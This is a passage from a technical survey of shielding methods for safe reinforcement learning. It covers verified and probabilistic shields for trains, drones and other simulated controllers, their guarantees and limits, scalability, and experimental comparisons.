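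Researchers have since extended program synthesis to programs that call language models. *SEVerA* (2026) describes a way to build such programs, attach a formally verified contract to each model call, and verify the whole program before deployment. It criticizes runtime shields because they check only the executions they observe and cannot guarantee safety on unseen inputs. That objection is fair for a threshold tuned in simulation, but not for a shield with an inductive invariant, which covers every state the modelled system can reach.

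### Staying safe during training

The shields described so far come after training, so they cannot protect a robot while its network is still learning by trial and error. An engineer could build a shield first and leave it in place, but a fixed shield takes no account of what the network has learned and may block useful behaviour. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, update the shield as training proceeds. Their method, REVEL, combines a network f, a simple program g and an inductive invariant φ that proves g safe:

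If every state that could follow f(s) lies in φ, take the action f(s). Otherwise take g(s).

Training repeats three steps:

1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current program, and combine the two in the form above.
2. Update: improve the network with ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving the program and the invariant unchanged.
3. Project: find a new program that imitates the improved combination, and prove it safe with a new invariant.

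The second step can change the network in any way without making the system unsafe, because the check blocks any action that might lead outside φ. Only the program needs a proof. This makes the method practical, because the verifiers of the time could not verify any of the benchmark networks within half an hour, and a training loop would have to repeat the verification many times.

The third step is the difficult one. The program divides the states into regions with flat boundaries and uses one linear rule in each. To improve it, REVEL splits a region in two, fits a new rule to each half and keeps the split if the program now imitates the combination more closely. During fitting, a verifier proves that every rule with coefficients in a small box around the current ones is safe. REVEL can then change the coefficients to any values in that box, and the verifier computes a new box around them.

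In 2018, Verma, Murali and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which also turns a trained policy into a readable program. Anderson and colleagues describe such earlier methods as heuristics for imitating a policy with a program of restricted form. REVEL further requires the program to be provably safe.

REVEL was compared with Constrained Policy Optimization, a method that tries to keep the expected total of safety violations below a limit. Constrained Policy Optimization violated the safety requirement in eight of ten tasks. Its average number of violations per training run in those tasks ranged from one in an obstacle-avoidance task to 673 in a cruise-control task and 9,906 for the pendulum. Some violations are to be expected, since the method only limits their expected total. REVEL's proofs rule out violations as long as the environment model is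 right.

REVEL's safety did not generally reduce its performance. It did better than Constrained Policy Optimization on four of the ten tasks and slightly worse on two. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four tasks. In the cruise-control task, the fixed shield made the car brake early, while REVEL learned to close the gap further before braking.

In eight of the ten tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its training time on shields. The slowest task took about 7.7 hours for the shields and 72 minutes for the network.

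REVEL also needs a good deal of human preparation, because someone has to supply the first safe program and a worst-case model. The model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and the proof holds only if the real next state is always in that set. Anderson and colleagues built these models by hand from the physics of each task, enclosing curved functions between straight-line bounds. The models stay fixed during training, and the safety properties cover a limited time.

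### Permissions from a theorem prover

The proofs above come from automatic solvers and apply to one system with particular numbers. In an interactive theorem prover, a person guides the proof and can leave quantities as symbols, so that one proof covers a whole family of systems. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this style of proof with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The statement to prove has this form:

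Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

In words, if the initial conditions hold, then the train is safe however many times the controller makes a decision and the physical world responds. The controller here is a set of permissions. The train may always brake, at a rate B. It may accelerate, at a rate A, only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where x is its position, v its speed and T the longest time until the next decision. The first three terms give its position after accelerating for T seconds, and the last gives the distance it would then need to stop. Suppose the train moves at 20 metres per second, T is one second, and both rates are one metre per second squared. It needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes now, but 241 metres if it accelerates first. With 220 metres left, it can still stop safely but may not accelerate.

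The proof covers the motion between decisions, over unlimited time, for all positive values of A, B and T. To turn it into a shield, an engineer extracts the test for acceleration and runs it on the train. A learned controller can then optimize speed, energy use and comfort, and the shield applies the brakes whenever the controller selects acceleration when the test fails.

The real train may still not behave like the one in the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) addresses this with justified speculative control, which checks both the learner's actions and whether the world has responded as the model predicts. As long as it has, the learner may choose freely among the permitted actions, and the safety proof applies to whatever it learns. If the observations contradict the model, the learner stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn a way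 back to states that the model describes.

The proof does not cover that return, because the model it depends on has already failed. The check also detects a mismatch only after it has happened, which may be too late for a fast vehicle. Even so, it lets the running system test an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden. Fulton and Platzer tried the approach on a simple model of adaptive cruise control and found that the learner kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning.

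### Proofs that tighten with experience

If engineers know little about a system, a fixed proof has to cover the worst case, and the shield will be overcautious. An earlier extension of justified speculative control began with a finite list of possible models and discarded those that observations contradicted. Feng and colleagues allow a continuous range of possibilities by putting adjustable bounds into the proof.

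In one of their examples, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The proof contains a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, which together give a braking rate that the train can certainly achieve:

guaranteed braking rate = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

At first the bounds are loose, so the shield stops the train early in case the brakes are weak. As measurements tighten the bounds, the shield lets the train brake later. The designer must prove that tightening a bound can never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one.

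Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is probabilistic. The designer sets a safety budget, which is the allowed probability of failure, such as one in a million, and each new estimate uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds and the guarantee still holds, but the shield can't become any more permissive. The main theorem is that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget.

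Spending the budget well takes some judgement. In another example, the slope of the track is unknown and changes the train's acceleration by an amount f(x) at position x. The shield combines earlier measurements into an upper bound:

f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ√(Σ λᵢ²)

ωᵢ is the measurement at position xᵢ, and the weights λᵢ add up to one. The constant k limits how quickly f can change along the track, σ is the size of the noise, and z grows as the estimate's share of the budget shrinks. Putting all the weight on the nearest measurement keeps the first term small, while spreading the weight over many measurements averages out the noise and shrinks the second term.

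A learned policy can choose the weights and how to use the budget, because a bad choice wastes budget but does not break the guarantee. However, it must choose without access to the measured values, and it may not reuse a measurement for a later decision. Otherwise it could select readings that happened to be favourable, and the stated probability would be wrong.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions. They compared it with an unshielded learner and with a fixed shield in the style of justified speculative control. The table shows averages over three training runs, and higher scores are better.

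| Task | Score, unshielded | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on regular tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

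Neither shield allowed a crash, and the adaptive one recovered most of the performance that the fixed one gave up. The difference was greatest at the river, where the robot isn't given the bridge's location. It never learned to cross with the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield treats the intruder as hostile until observations show that it is following the collision-avoidance rules, after which a gentler manoeuvre is enough. Even after training, the unshielded aircraft crashed 25 times on average in tests.

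Shielding took between 2% and 14% of training time. The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove, and KeYmaera X proved 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Writing a correct model also takes expertise, and the tool cannot check that the model matches the real system.

The adjustable bounds cover only the unknowns that the designer has declared. The proof assumes that the equations have the right form, that the noise is independent between measurements and follows a known distribution, and that limits such as k are correct. In the braking example, θ and φ are constants, so the proof would not cover a train whose brakes weaken as they heat up. Bounds learned while the brakes were cool would let that train brake too late.

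## How is a shield computed, and what does it promise?

The train shields in the previous section needed a theorem prover and a person to write the condition for acceleration. If the environment model has a finite number of states, a computer can find every safe action automatically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* does this by treating the environment as the opponent in a game. The result is an absolute shield, which blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely.

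### A game against the environment

In each turn of the game, the agent picks an action and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The agent loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. A state is dangerous if the environment can force a loss from there whatever the agent does. The algorithm finds these states by working backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in a marked state.
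3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are unmarked. The computing time is proportional to the size of the model.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the method with a delivery drone, and a simplified version is small enough to work through by hand. The drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to C from south to north, with open sky beyond row C. A building fills column 5. At each step the drone heads north or east, but the wind may push it north-east instead.

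The algorithm first marks the building: 5A, 5B and 5C. It then marks 4A and 4B, because from either cell the wind can turn a move north into a crash, and a move east always ends in the building. It leaves 4C unmarked, because a move north from there clears the building with or without wind. The next pass marks 3A, where a move north could end in 4B and a move east always ends in 4A or 4B. Another pass finds nothing new. The shield allows these moves:

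| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north, east | north | dangerous | building |
| A | north, east | north | dangerous | dangerous | building |

A check for collisions on only the next move would let the drone fly east from 2A to 3A, since 3A is two cells from the building. Solving the game rules out this move because a series of gusts could make a crash unavoidable from 3A.

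The same method can handle timing requirements. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. While it is open, one to two litres flow in every second, and up to one litre flows out. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six litres could flow in before the valve may close again. This game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The agent learns to minimize the heater's energy use, but the shield needs no information about it.

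### What the absolute shield guarantees

The shield guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state, during training or afterwards, whatever actions the agent proposes. This guarantee assumes that the model includes everything the real environment can do and that the system starts in an unmarked state. The unmarked states form an inductive invariant because each has at least one action that is certain to lead to an unmarked state.

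*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* also proves that the shield interferes as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation regardless of what the agent does next. Allowing more actions would therefore require a more precise model.

The model can be coarse and doesn't need probabilities, but it must include everything that could happen. If the environment does something the model excludes, the run counts as a win for the agent in the game. A rule like this is necessary because no shield could guard against an environment that can do anything, but it means the guarantee ends as soon as the model proves wrong.

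In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers packages while a second drone is modeled as trying to hit it. The shielded agent never collided, as the proof guarantees. It also learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, because it did not have to learn to avoid the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions too, and earned a similar reward.

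Earlier tests gave similar results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a simulated car with a shield never hit a wall while learning to drive around a block, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. An agent trained this way may keep proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them and the agent never experiences the consequences.

### Allowing a small risk

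An absolute shield treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one. If a motor could fail at any moment, every state might be dangerous, and no absolute shield would exist. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a model with probabilities. They define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then makes the safest possible choice at every later step:

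risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × minₐ′ risk(s′, a′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and an unsafe state has a risk of 1.

Suppose the wind in the grid example pushes the drone off course 5% of the time. Moving north from 4B then has a 5% risk of hitting the building, because the drone either hits it immediately or reaches 4C, where it can avoid the building with certainty. Moving north from 3A has a risk of only 0.25%, because the wind would have to push the drone twice in a row. The absolute shield keeps the drone out of 3A, but a shield with a 1% threshold would let it in.

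That shield still has to do something if the wind pushes the drone into 4B, where even the safest move exceeds 1%. The tool described by Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, then allows only the least risky actions. Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ risk of the safest action in s

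where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves at least one action, but it has a side effect: if the safest action carries no risk at all, the shield blocks every action that carries any.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the video game Pac-Man, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned in small mazes. They computed the risk of being caught over only the next ten steps, because the probability over an unlimited time is often 100% and errors in the learned model add up over longer horizons. In a small maze with one ghost, shielding raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because ten steps did not give enough warning to avoid being surrounded.

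A second drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how the threshold changes behaviour. The drone must deliver a package past several buildings, and in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The shields look 20 steps ahead.

| Risk threshold | Path the drone learned |
|---|---|
| No shield | The shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings |
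| 5% | Between the buildings, slightly farther from them |
| 3% | Between the buildings, slightly farther from them |
| 0% | The longest route, all the way around a building |

Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. Shielded agents that were allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the one with a threshold of zero. In this task, a shield that allowed a small risk blocked the worst routes without forcing the drone into a long detour.

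Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% on a slippery path beside lava. Both shields kept the agent away from the edge, and it rarely fell in. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Permitted risks add up

The chance of a crash over a whole flight can exceed 5% even when the shield's threshold is 5%. The shield calculates the risk of each action by assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterward, but it doesn't force the agent to do so. At the next step, the shield repeats the calculation and may permit another risk.

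*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the total risk over four steps should not exceed 10%. Suppose action A is always safe and action B has a 10% chance of causing an accident each time. The agent can take B once and stay within the limit. At every step, however, the shield finds that B followed by nothing but A would meet the limit, so it allows B. An agent that takes B four times has an accident with probability

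1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, or 34.4%

which is more than three times the limit. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability.

The shield could instead record that the agent has already taken B and block B from then on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues against this because such shields are hard to compute and tend to be too cautious, blocking actions because of earlier risks that led to no harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a memoryless shield because it is easier to compute. That shield ignores past risk, so it can let the agent reach a state where no action meets the threshold.

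To limit the total risk over a run, the designer can cap the sum of the risks permitted at each step. *RECREG* (2026) uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one accident is at most the sum of the chances of each. Allowing 2.5% at each of four steps would keep the total to at most 10%. For a run of unlimited length, the allowances would have to shrink, for instance by halving at each step, and the shield would soon allow almost no risk.

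*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that evaluates a whole series of actions at once, such as driving to the next intersection. The shield multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe, as in the 0.9⁴ example above, and averages over the ways the drive could go. In one simulated city, it reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent choosing among the same series of actions. A neural network estimates these probabilities from experience, so the result is evidence of safer behaviour but not a verified guarantee.

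### Why a probability limit conflicts with full freedom

The absolute shield keeps every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that a shield cannot, in general, do both once the specification allows some risk. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield does both.

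In one example, a random event first sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose a careful action, which is safe, or a risky action, which always ends in an accident. The total probability of an accident must not exceed 0.5.

| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| risky | careful | 0.5 | yes |
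| careful | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose the agent has gone left and proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the risky action only on the left. If the shield allows the action, it must block the risky action on the right, because otherwise an agent that takes it on both sides would always have an accident. Blocking it on the right interferes with the safe policy that takes the risky action only there.

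The total risk depends on what the agent would do on both sides, but the shield observes only the side the agent reached. More computing power would not help, because the missing information is about something that did not happen. The problem disappears when the risk limit is zero, because an action that could cause an accident on one side is then unacceptable whatever the agent would do on the other.

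### Shields that give up one of the two

A shield must therefore make an assumption about the paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues describe an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices there. In the example, it allows the risky action on both the left and the right, because each alone uses up exactly the permitted 0.5. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it also allows the policy whose total risk is 1.

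A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous choices on all other paths. When the agent goes left, the shield assumes that the agent would have taken the risky action on the right, which would already use up the limit, so it blocks the risky action on the left. It blocks the risky action on the right for the same reason. This keeps every policy within the limit, but the actual risk is zero, so the agent uses none of the 0.5 risk that the specification permits.

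A saturated shield stays within the limit but would exceed it if it permitted any additional policy. In the example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A shield can also divide the risk, for instance by allowing the risky action with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof doesn't show how to find one.

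They do provide a way to approach one, using a log of choices that an agent has proposed. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through the log in order and adds each choice if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The order matters because an unimportant choice early in the log can leave too little of the limit for a more useful one later.

The log can also grow while the agent is running, as long as the shield changes only between runs. If the shield changed during a run, it could accept the risky action on whichever side the agent had gone, left or right, and the agent would have an accident every time.

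Heck and colleagues compared these shields in 36 combinations, using four simulated tasks with three agents and three risk limits for each. An additive version of Jansen and colleagues' shield, which checks each step separately, exceeded the limit in 12 of them. The table shows selected results for agents trained to maximize reward without regard to safety. Each entry gives the total risk, followed by the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed.

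| Task | Risk limit | Absolute shield | Step-by-step shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 0%, 2% allowed | 0%, 2% allowed | 10%, 20% allowed |
| Power management | 5% | 0%, 77% allowed | 48%, 100% allowed | 5%, 85% allowed |
| Drone delivery, smaller model | 20% | 0%, 21% allowed | 24%, 100% allowed | 20%, 66% allowed |
| Drone delivery, larger model | 20% | 0%, 16% allowed | 14%, 92% allowed | 20%, 74% allowed |

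The step-by-step shield often made no difference or was as strict as the absolute one. In the power-management task and the smaller drone task, it blocked nothing, so the agents were as dangerous as unshielded ones. In the larger drone task, it did better than the log-based shield on both measures, although no proof had guaranteed this. The pessimistic shield was as restrictive as the absolute one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the step-by-step one.

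The log-based shields were practical on these small tasks. Even the slowest version, which kept adding choices between runs, made about 700 checks a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. In most cases they came close to their final permissiveness after processing about 40,000 recorded choices. All of this requires a model with correct probabilities.

### Asking the agent to divide the risk

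The impossibility result applies to shields that see only the run so far and the agent's current choice. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require more information from the agent. Each state comes with a risk budget, the highest probability of a violation still permitted from there. When the agent chooses an action, it must also assign a budget to every state that could follow. The shield enforces two rules:

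- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget smaller than the risk that would remain there even with the safest choices.

In the left-right example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. To take a risk on the left, it assigns a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. To take a risk on the right, it does the opposite. Taking risks on both sides would require an average of 1, so the shield rules it out. In the four-step example, taking action B once uses the entire 10% budget, after which only action A is available.

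Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that this limits the total risk both during and after training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) went further and proved that, under mild conditions, its shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe one, even if the probabilities are known only within certain ranges. Because the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act, engineers can't simply attach such a shield to a finished policy that outputs only actions.

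### Why liveness is harder to enforce

All of these shields enforce safety properties, which a drone may satisfy by hovering in one place forever. The requirement that it eventually deliver the package is a liveness property.

A limited battery can turn this into a safety problem by imposing a deadline. Suppose hovering and flying each use one unit of charge per step, there is no wind, and the drone is four steps from its destination. An absolute shield can treat a state as unsafe if the drone has too little charge to cover the remaining distance. The drone may then hover until it has four units left, after which the shield allows only moves towards the destination.

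A safety shield can keep a delivery drone's destination reachable, but it can't make the drone go there. If the drone has an unlimited power supply, there is no last moment at which the shield must act. Any particular intervention may therefore be premature, but if the shield never intervenes, the package may never arrive.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that, under certain assumptions about the agent, keeping the destination reachable is enough to ensure that the agent gets there. If the agent sometimes picks an allowed action at random, as many learning algorithms do, it will eventually try every allowed action. In a finite model where the destination always remains reachable, it arrives with probability 1, although this could take a very long time. The argument no longer holds if engineers turn off random exploration after training.

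Without such an assumption, the shield must sometimes force the agent to make progress, and the designer has to decide when. One approach penalizes both violating the requirement and interfering with the agent, then looks for a good balance between the two. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that enforces liveness as well as safety on policies that have already been trained. Users can adjust how much it interferes and update the requirements over time. The paper demonstrates both features on a mobile-robot benchmark.

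## How far do the proofs reach when a system is large or its model is uncertain?

Most of the systems proved safe so far have only a few state variables and a model written in advance. Real machines often have more variables and less reliable models. Extra variables increase the computation a proof requires, and an uncertain model weakens its guarantee.

### How cost grows with each variable

The games in the previous section need a finite list of states. For a physical system, an engineer can produce one by dividing each variable's range into cells and treating each combination of cells as a state. With 100 cells per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of states by 100. The last column shows how long a computer would take to visit every state once, at a billion states per second.

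| State variables | Example | Combinations | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pendulum | 10^4 | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | Cart-pole | 10^8 | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 12 | Quadrotor moving freely | 10^24 | 32 million years |

Solving the game takes many passes over its states, and each visit to a state requires checking every action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reports that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a leading method for finding the states from which a controller can still avoid danger, is infeasible with more than four variables.

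The specification can also increase the number of states in a shield's model. In a gridworld with 225 cells, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues required an agent that hits a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more. Tracking this requirement takes 22 memory states, so the shield's model has 225 × 22 = 4,950 states.

Methods that describe sets of states by formulas or simple shapes avoid the grid, and the computation they need grows more slowly as variables are added. Zhu and colleagues usually use polynomials of degree four for their barrier certificates. Such a polynomial has 15 coefficients for two variables and 7,315 for 18, which helps explain how they could verify an oscillator with 18 variables. However, simple shapes can cause false alarms, and a large number of steps can by itself make verification fail, as when VESPA ran out of memory on cart-pole.

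### Making the problem smaller

One way to shield a large system is to leave out variables that cannot affect safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built a shield for a version of Pac-Man in which the player collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The map has 28 free cells, so for every placement of the player and the ghost there are up to 2^28 (about 268 million) arrangements of coins. Because the coins affect only the score, the shield ignores them and needs 4,624 states.

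The engineer has to judge correctly which details the model can leave out. In the original Pac-Man arcade game, some pellets briefly let the player eat the ghosts, so a model without pellets would be wrong about when the ghosts are dangerous.

Splitting a system into parts can reduce the number of combinations even more. Ten cars in a row, each with a position and a speed, have 20 variables and 10^40 combinations, while nine separate models of neighbouring pairs have 9 × 10^8 in total. Each pair's proof needs an assumption about the other cars, such as a limit on how hard the front car of the pair can brake. Krasowski and colleagues describe a similar practice in which engineers use a small model and add a disturbance term for whatever it leaves out. A large term lets the proof cover more of what the model omits, but the cars will keep wider gaps than they need.

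A shield can also reduce computation by looking only a few steps ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect of this shorter lookahead in two tasks. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In the gravity task, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The table shows the share of unsafe runs after training, followed by the average reward.

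| Steps ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% unsafe, reward 9.6 | 47.1% unsafe, reward 24.6 |
| 50 | 40.1% unsafe, reward 9.6 | 13.2% unsafe, reward 19.4 |
| 75 | 40.1% unsafe, reward 9.6 | 6.9% unsafe, reward 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% unsafe, reward 5.1 | 4.0% unsafe, reward 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% unsafe, reward 5.1 | 1.5% unsafe, reward 1.2 |

At the crossroads, a lookahead of 75 steps was no better than one of six. In the gravity task, a longer lookahead steadily improved safety, but at 200 steps the agent earned little reward.

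A short lookahead can be enough to ensure safety if it must end in a set of states already proved safe. Before allowing an action, the shield checks that a backup controller could then bring the system into this set, called an inductive invariant, within a few steps and keep it there. Designers must first find the backup controller and its invariant, which can be the hardest part.

### Masking, replacing or projecting unsafe actions

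Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of handling unsafe actions. Masking is a form of pre-shielding, in which the agent can choose only from the safe actions. Replacement and projection are forms of post-shielding. Replacement substitutes a safe action, either chosen at random or supplied by a backup controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed action. If the agent proposes a thrust of 0.8 and anything above 0.6 is unsafe, projection changes it to 0.6.

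The two tasks were to balance a pendulum, which has two state variables, and to hold a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane, which has six. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents with five learning algorithms, ten times each. Within each task, every shield used the same invariant, so the shields differed only in how they handled unsafe actions.

None of the shielded agents violated the safety requirement, which the proof implies as long as disturbances stay within the modelled limits. The rewards are more informative, especially for the quadrotor, where they differed more between methods. The table shows average rewards after training for two widely used algorithms, PPO and TD3. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages in the shielded columns show how often the shield changed an action.

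| Algorithm | No shield | Random replacement | Backup replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86, 94% violations | −0.39, 23% | −0.27, 27% | −0.31, 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11, no violations | −0.13, 2% | −0.34, 41% | −0.34, 46% | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90, 95% violations | −0.19, 12% | −0.26, 5% | −0.25, 26% | −0.16 |

Masking has no comparable intervention rate, because the agent never proposes an unsafe action.

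Random replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms, but the ranking varied by algorithm, and masking scored highest for TD3. The earlier finding that pre-shielded agents did better than post-shielded ones therefore does not always hold. PPO with a fixed list of actions learned to fly safely without a shield, and none of the shields in the table improved its score.

Projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have almost no safe actions left. This helps to explain projection's high intervention rates. Small rounding errors can also make the search for the nearest safe action fail, so projection still needs a backup.

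Masking was restrictive for a different reason. With continuous actions, the method Krasowski and colleagues used requires the allowed range to have the same centre as the full range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and those up to 0.2 are safe, the mask allows only −0.2 to 0.2 and discards two thirds of the safe range.

### When shielding speeds up learning

Shielded agents in this benchmark learned about as fast as unshielded ones or faster, and scored better at the start of training. They had fewer actions to try and did not have to learn from failures.

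The benefit can be larger when rewards are rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that first chooses between a dead end, a route that always reaches the goal and a route that sometimes ends in disaster. If it chooses at random, it takes the reliable route only a third of the time. If the risky route is also shorter, its rewards may influence learning sooner and make it look better than the reliable one. A shield that rules out dead ends and disasters leaves only the reliable route.

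*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) reports that a shielded cart-pole agent reached its best performance more than ten times faster than agents trained by two standard methods that limit expected violations. The shield may not account for all of the speedup, because Goodall's agent also trains inside a learned model of the system, which the other methods do not use.

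A shield slows learning when it blocks experience the agent needs. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, agents that could explore only permitted actions stopped looking once the shield had found an acceptable route, which kept them from finding better routes in two of five tasks. Updating the shield during training can also temporarily set the agent back, because it has to adapt to new restrictions.

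Crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out, as recommended earlier, can make PPO perform worse, because PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor task, this change raised the intervention rate from 2% to 82% and lowered the score from −0.13 to −0.42 for PPO with a fixed list of actions and random replacement.

A fixed penalty for each unsafe proposal worked better. With backup replacement, it cut the same algorithm's intervention rate from 41% to 1% and improved its score from −0.34 to −0.19.

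Carr and colleagues also suggest using an overcautious shield only at the start of training, although removing it ends the formal guarantee. The agent can keep the performance it has gained if engineers phase the shield out slowly, but if they switch it off suddenly, the agent has to learn to avoid some unsafe actions that the shield used to block.

### What remains without an exact model

Building the absolute shields in the previous section requires knowing which outcomes are possible, and building probabilistic shields also requires knowing how likely those outcomes are. Four methods relax these requirements.

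| Work | What is unknown | Confidence | Assumption behind it | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (June 2026) | Transition probabilities | 95% that the learned ranges are right | A simulator can try every action in every state, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability is known | 4,950 states |
| *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* (August 2026) | Transition probabilities | 90% in one version, none in the default | The list of possible transitions is correct | 2,000 states |
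| Goodall (February 2026) | Equations of motion | At least 90% to 99% that a run is safe, if the learned model is well calibrated | A backup controller and its invariant are available, and prediction errors are roughly normal | 11 observed variables, 3 action variables |
| Carr and colleagues (2023) | Transition probabilities and part of the current state | Certainty | The model includes every possible transition | Six small tasks, with a size setting of at most 7 |

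### Learning the probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator to try each action in each state many times, then turn the counts into ranges for the true probabilities. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within these ranges. Suppose 1,000 ranges must all be right with 95% confidence. An outcome that never occurs in 1,000 trials could then still have a probability of up to about 1%. After 20,000 trials without it, the limit falls to about 0.05%.

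The 95% is the confidence in the model and is separate from the risk that the specification allows. In the basic Pac-Man task, the specification allows the player to be caught with a probability of up to 5%, so the guarantee is 95% confidence that the risk is no more than 5%. In several other tasks, including a slippery version of Pac-Man, the specification allows a risk of 50%.

No number of trials can show that an unseen transition is impossible. The method therefore needs either a list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for any possible transition. With a minimum of 1%, for example, enough trials can make it very unlikely that a transition has been missed.

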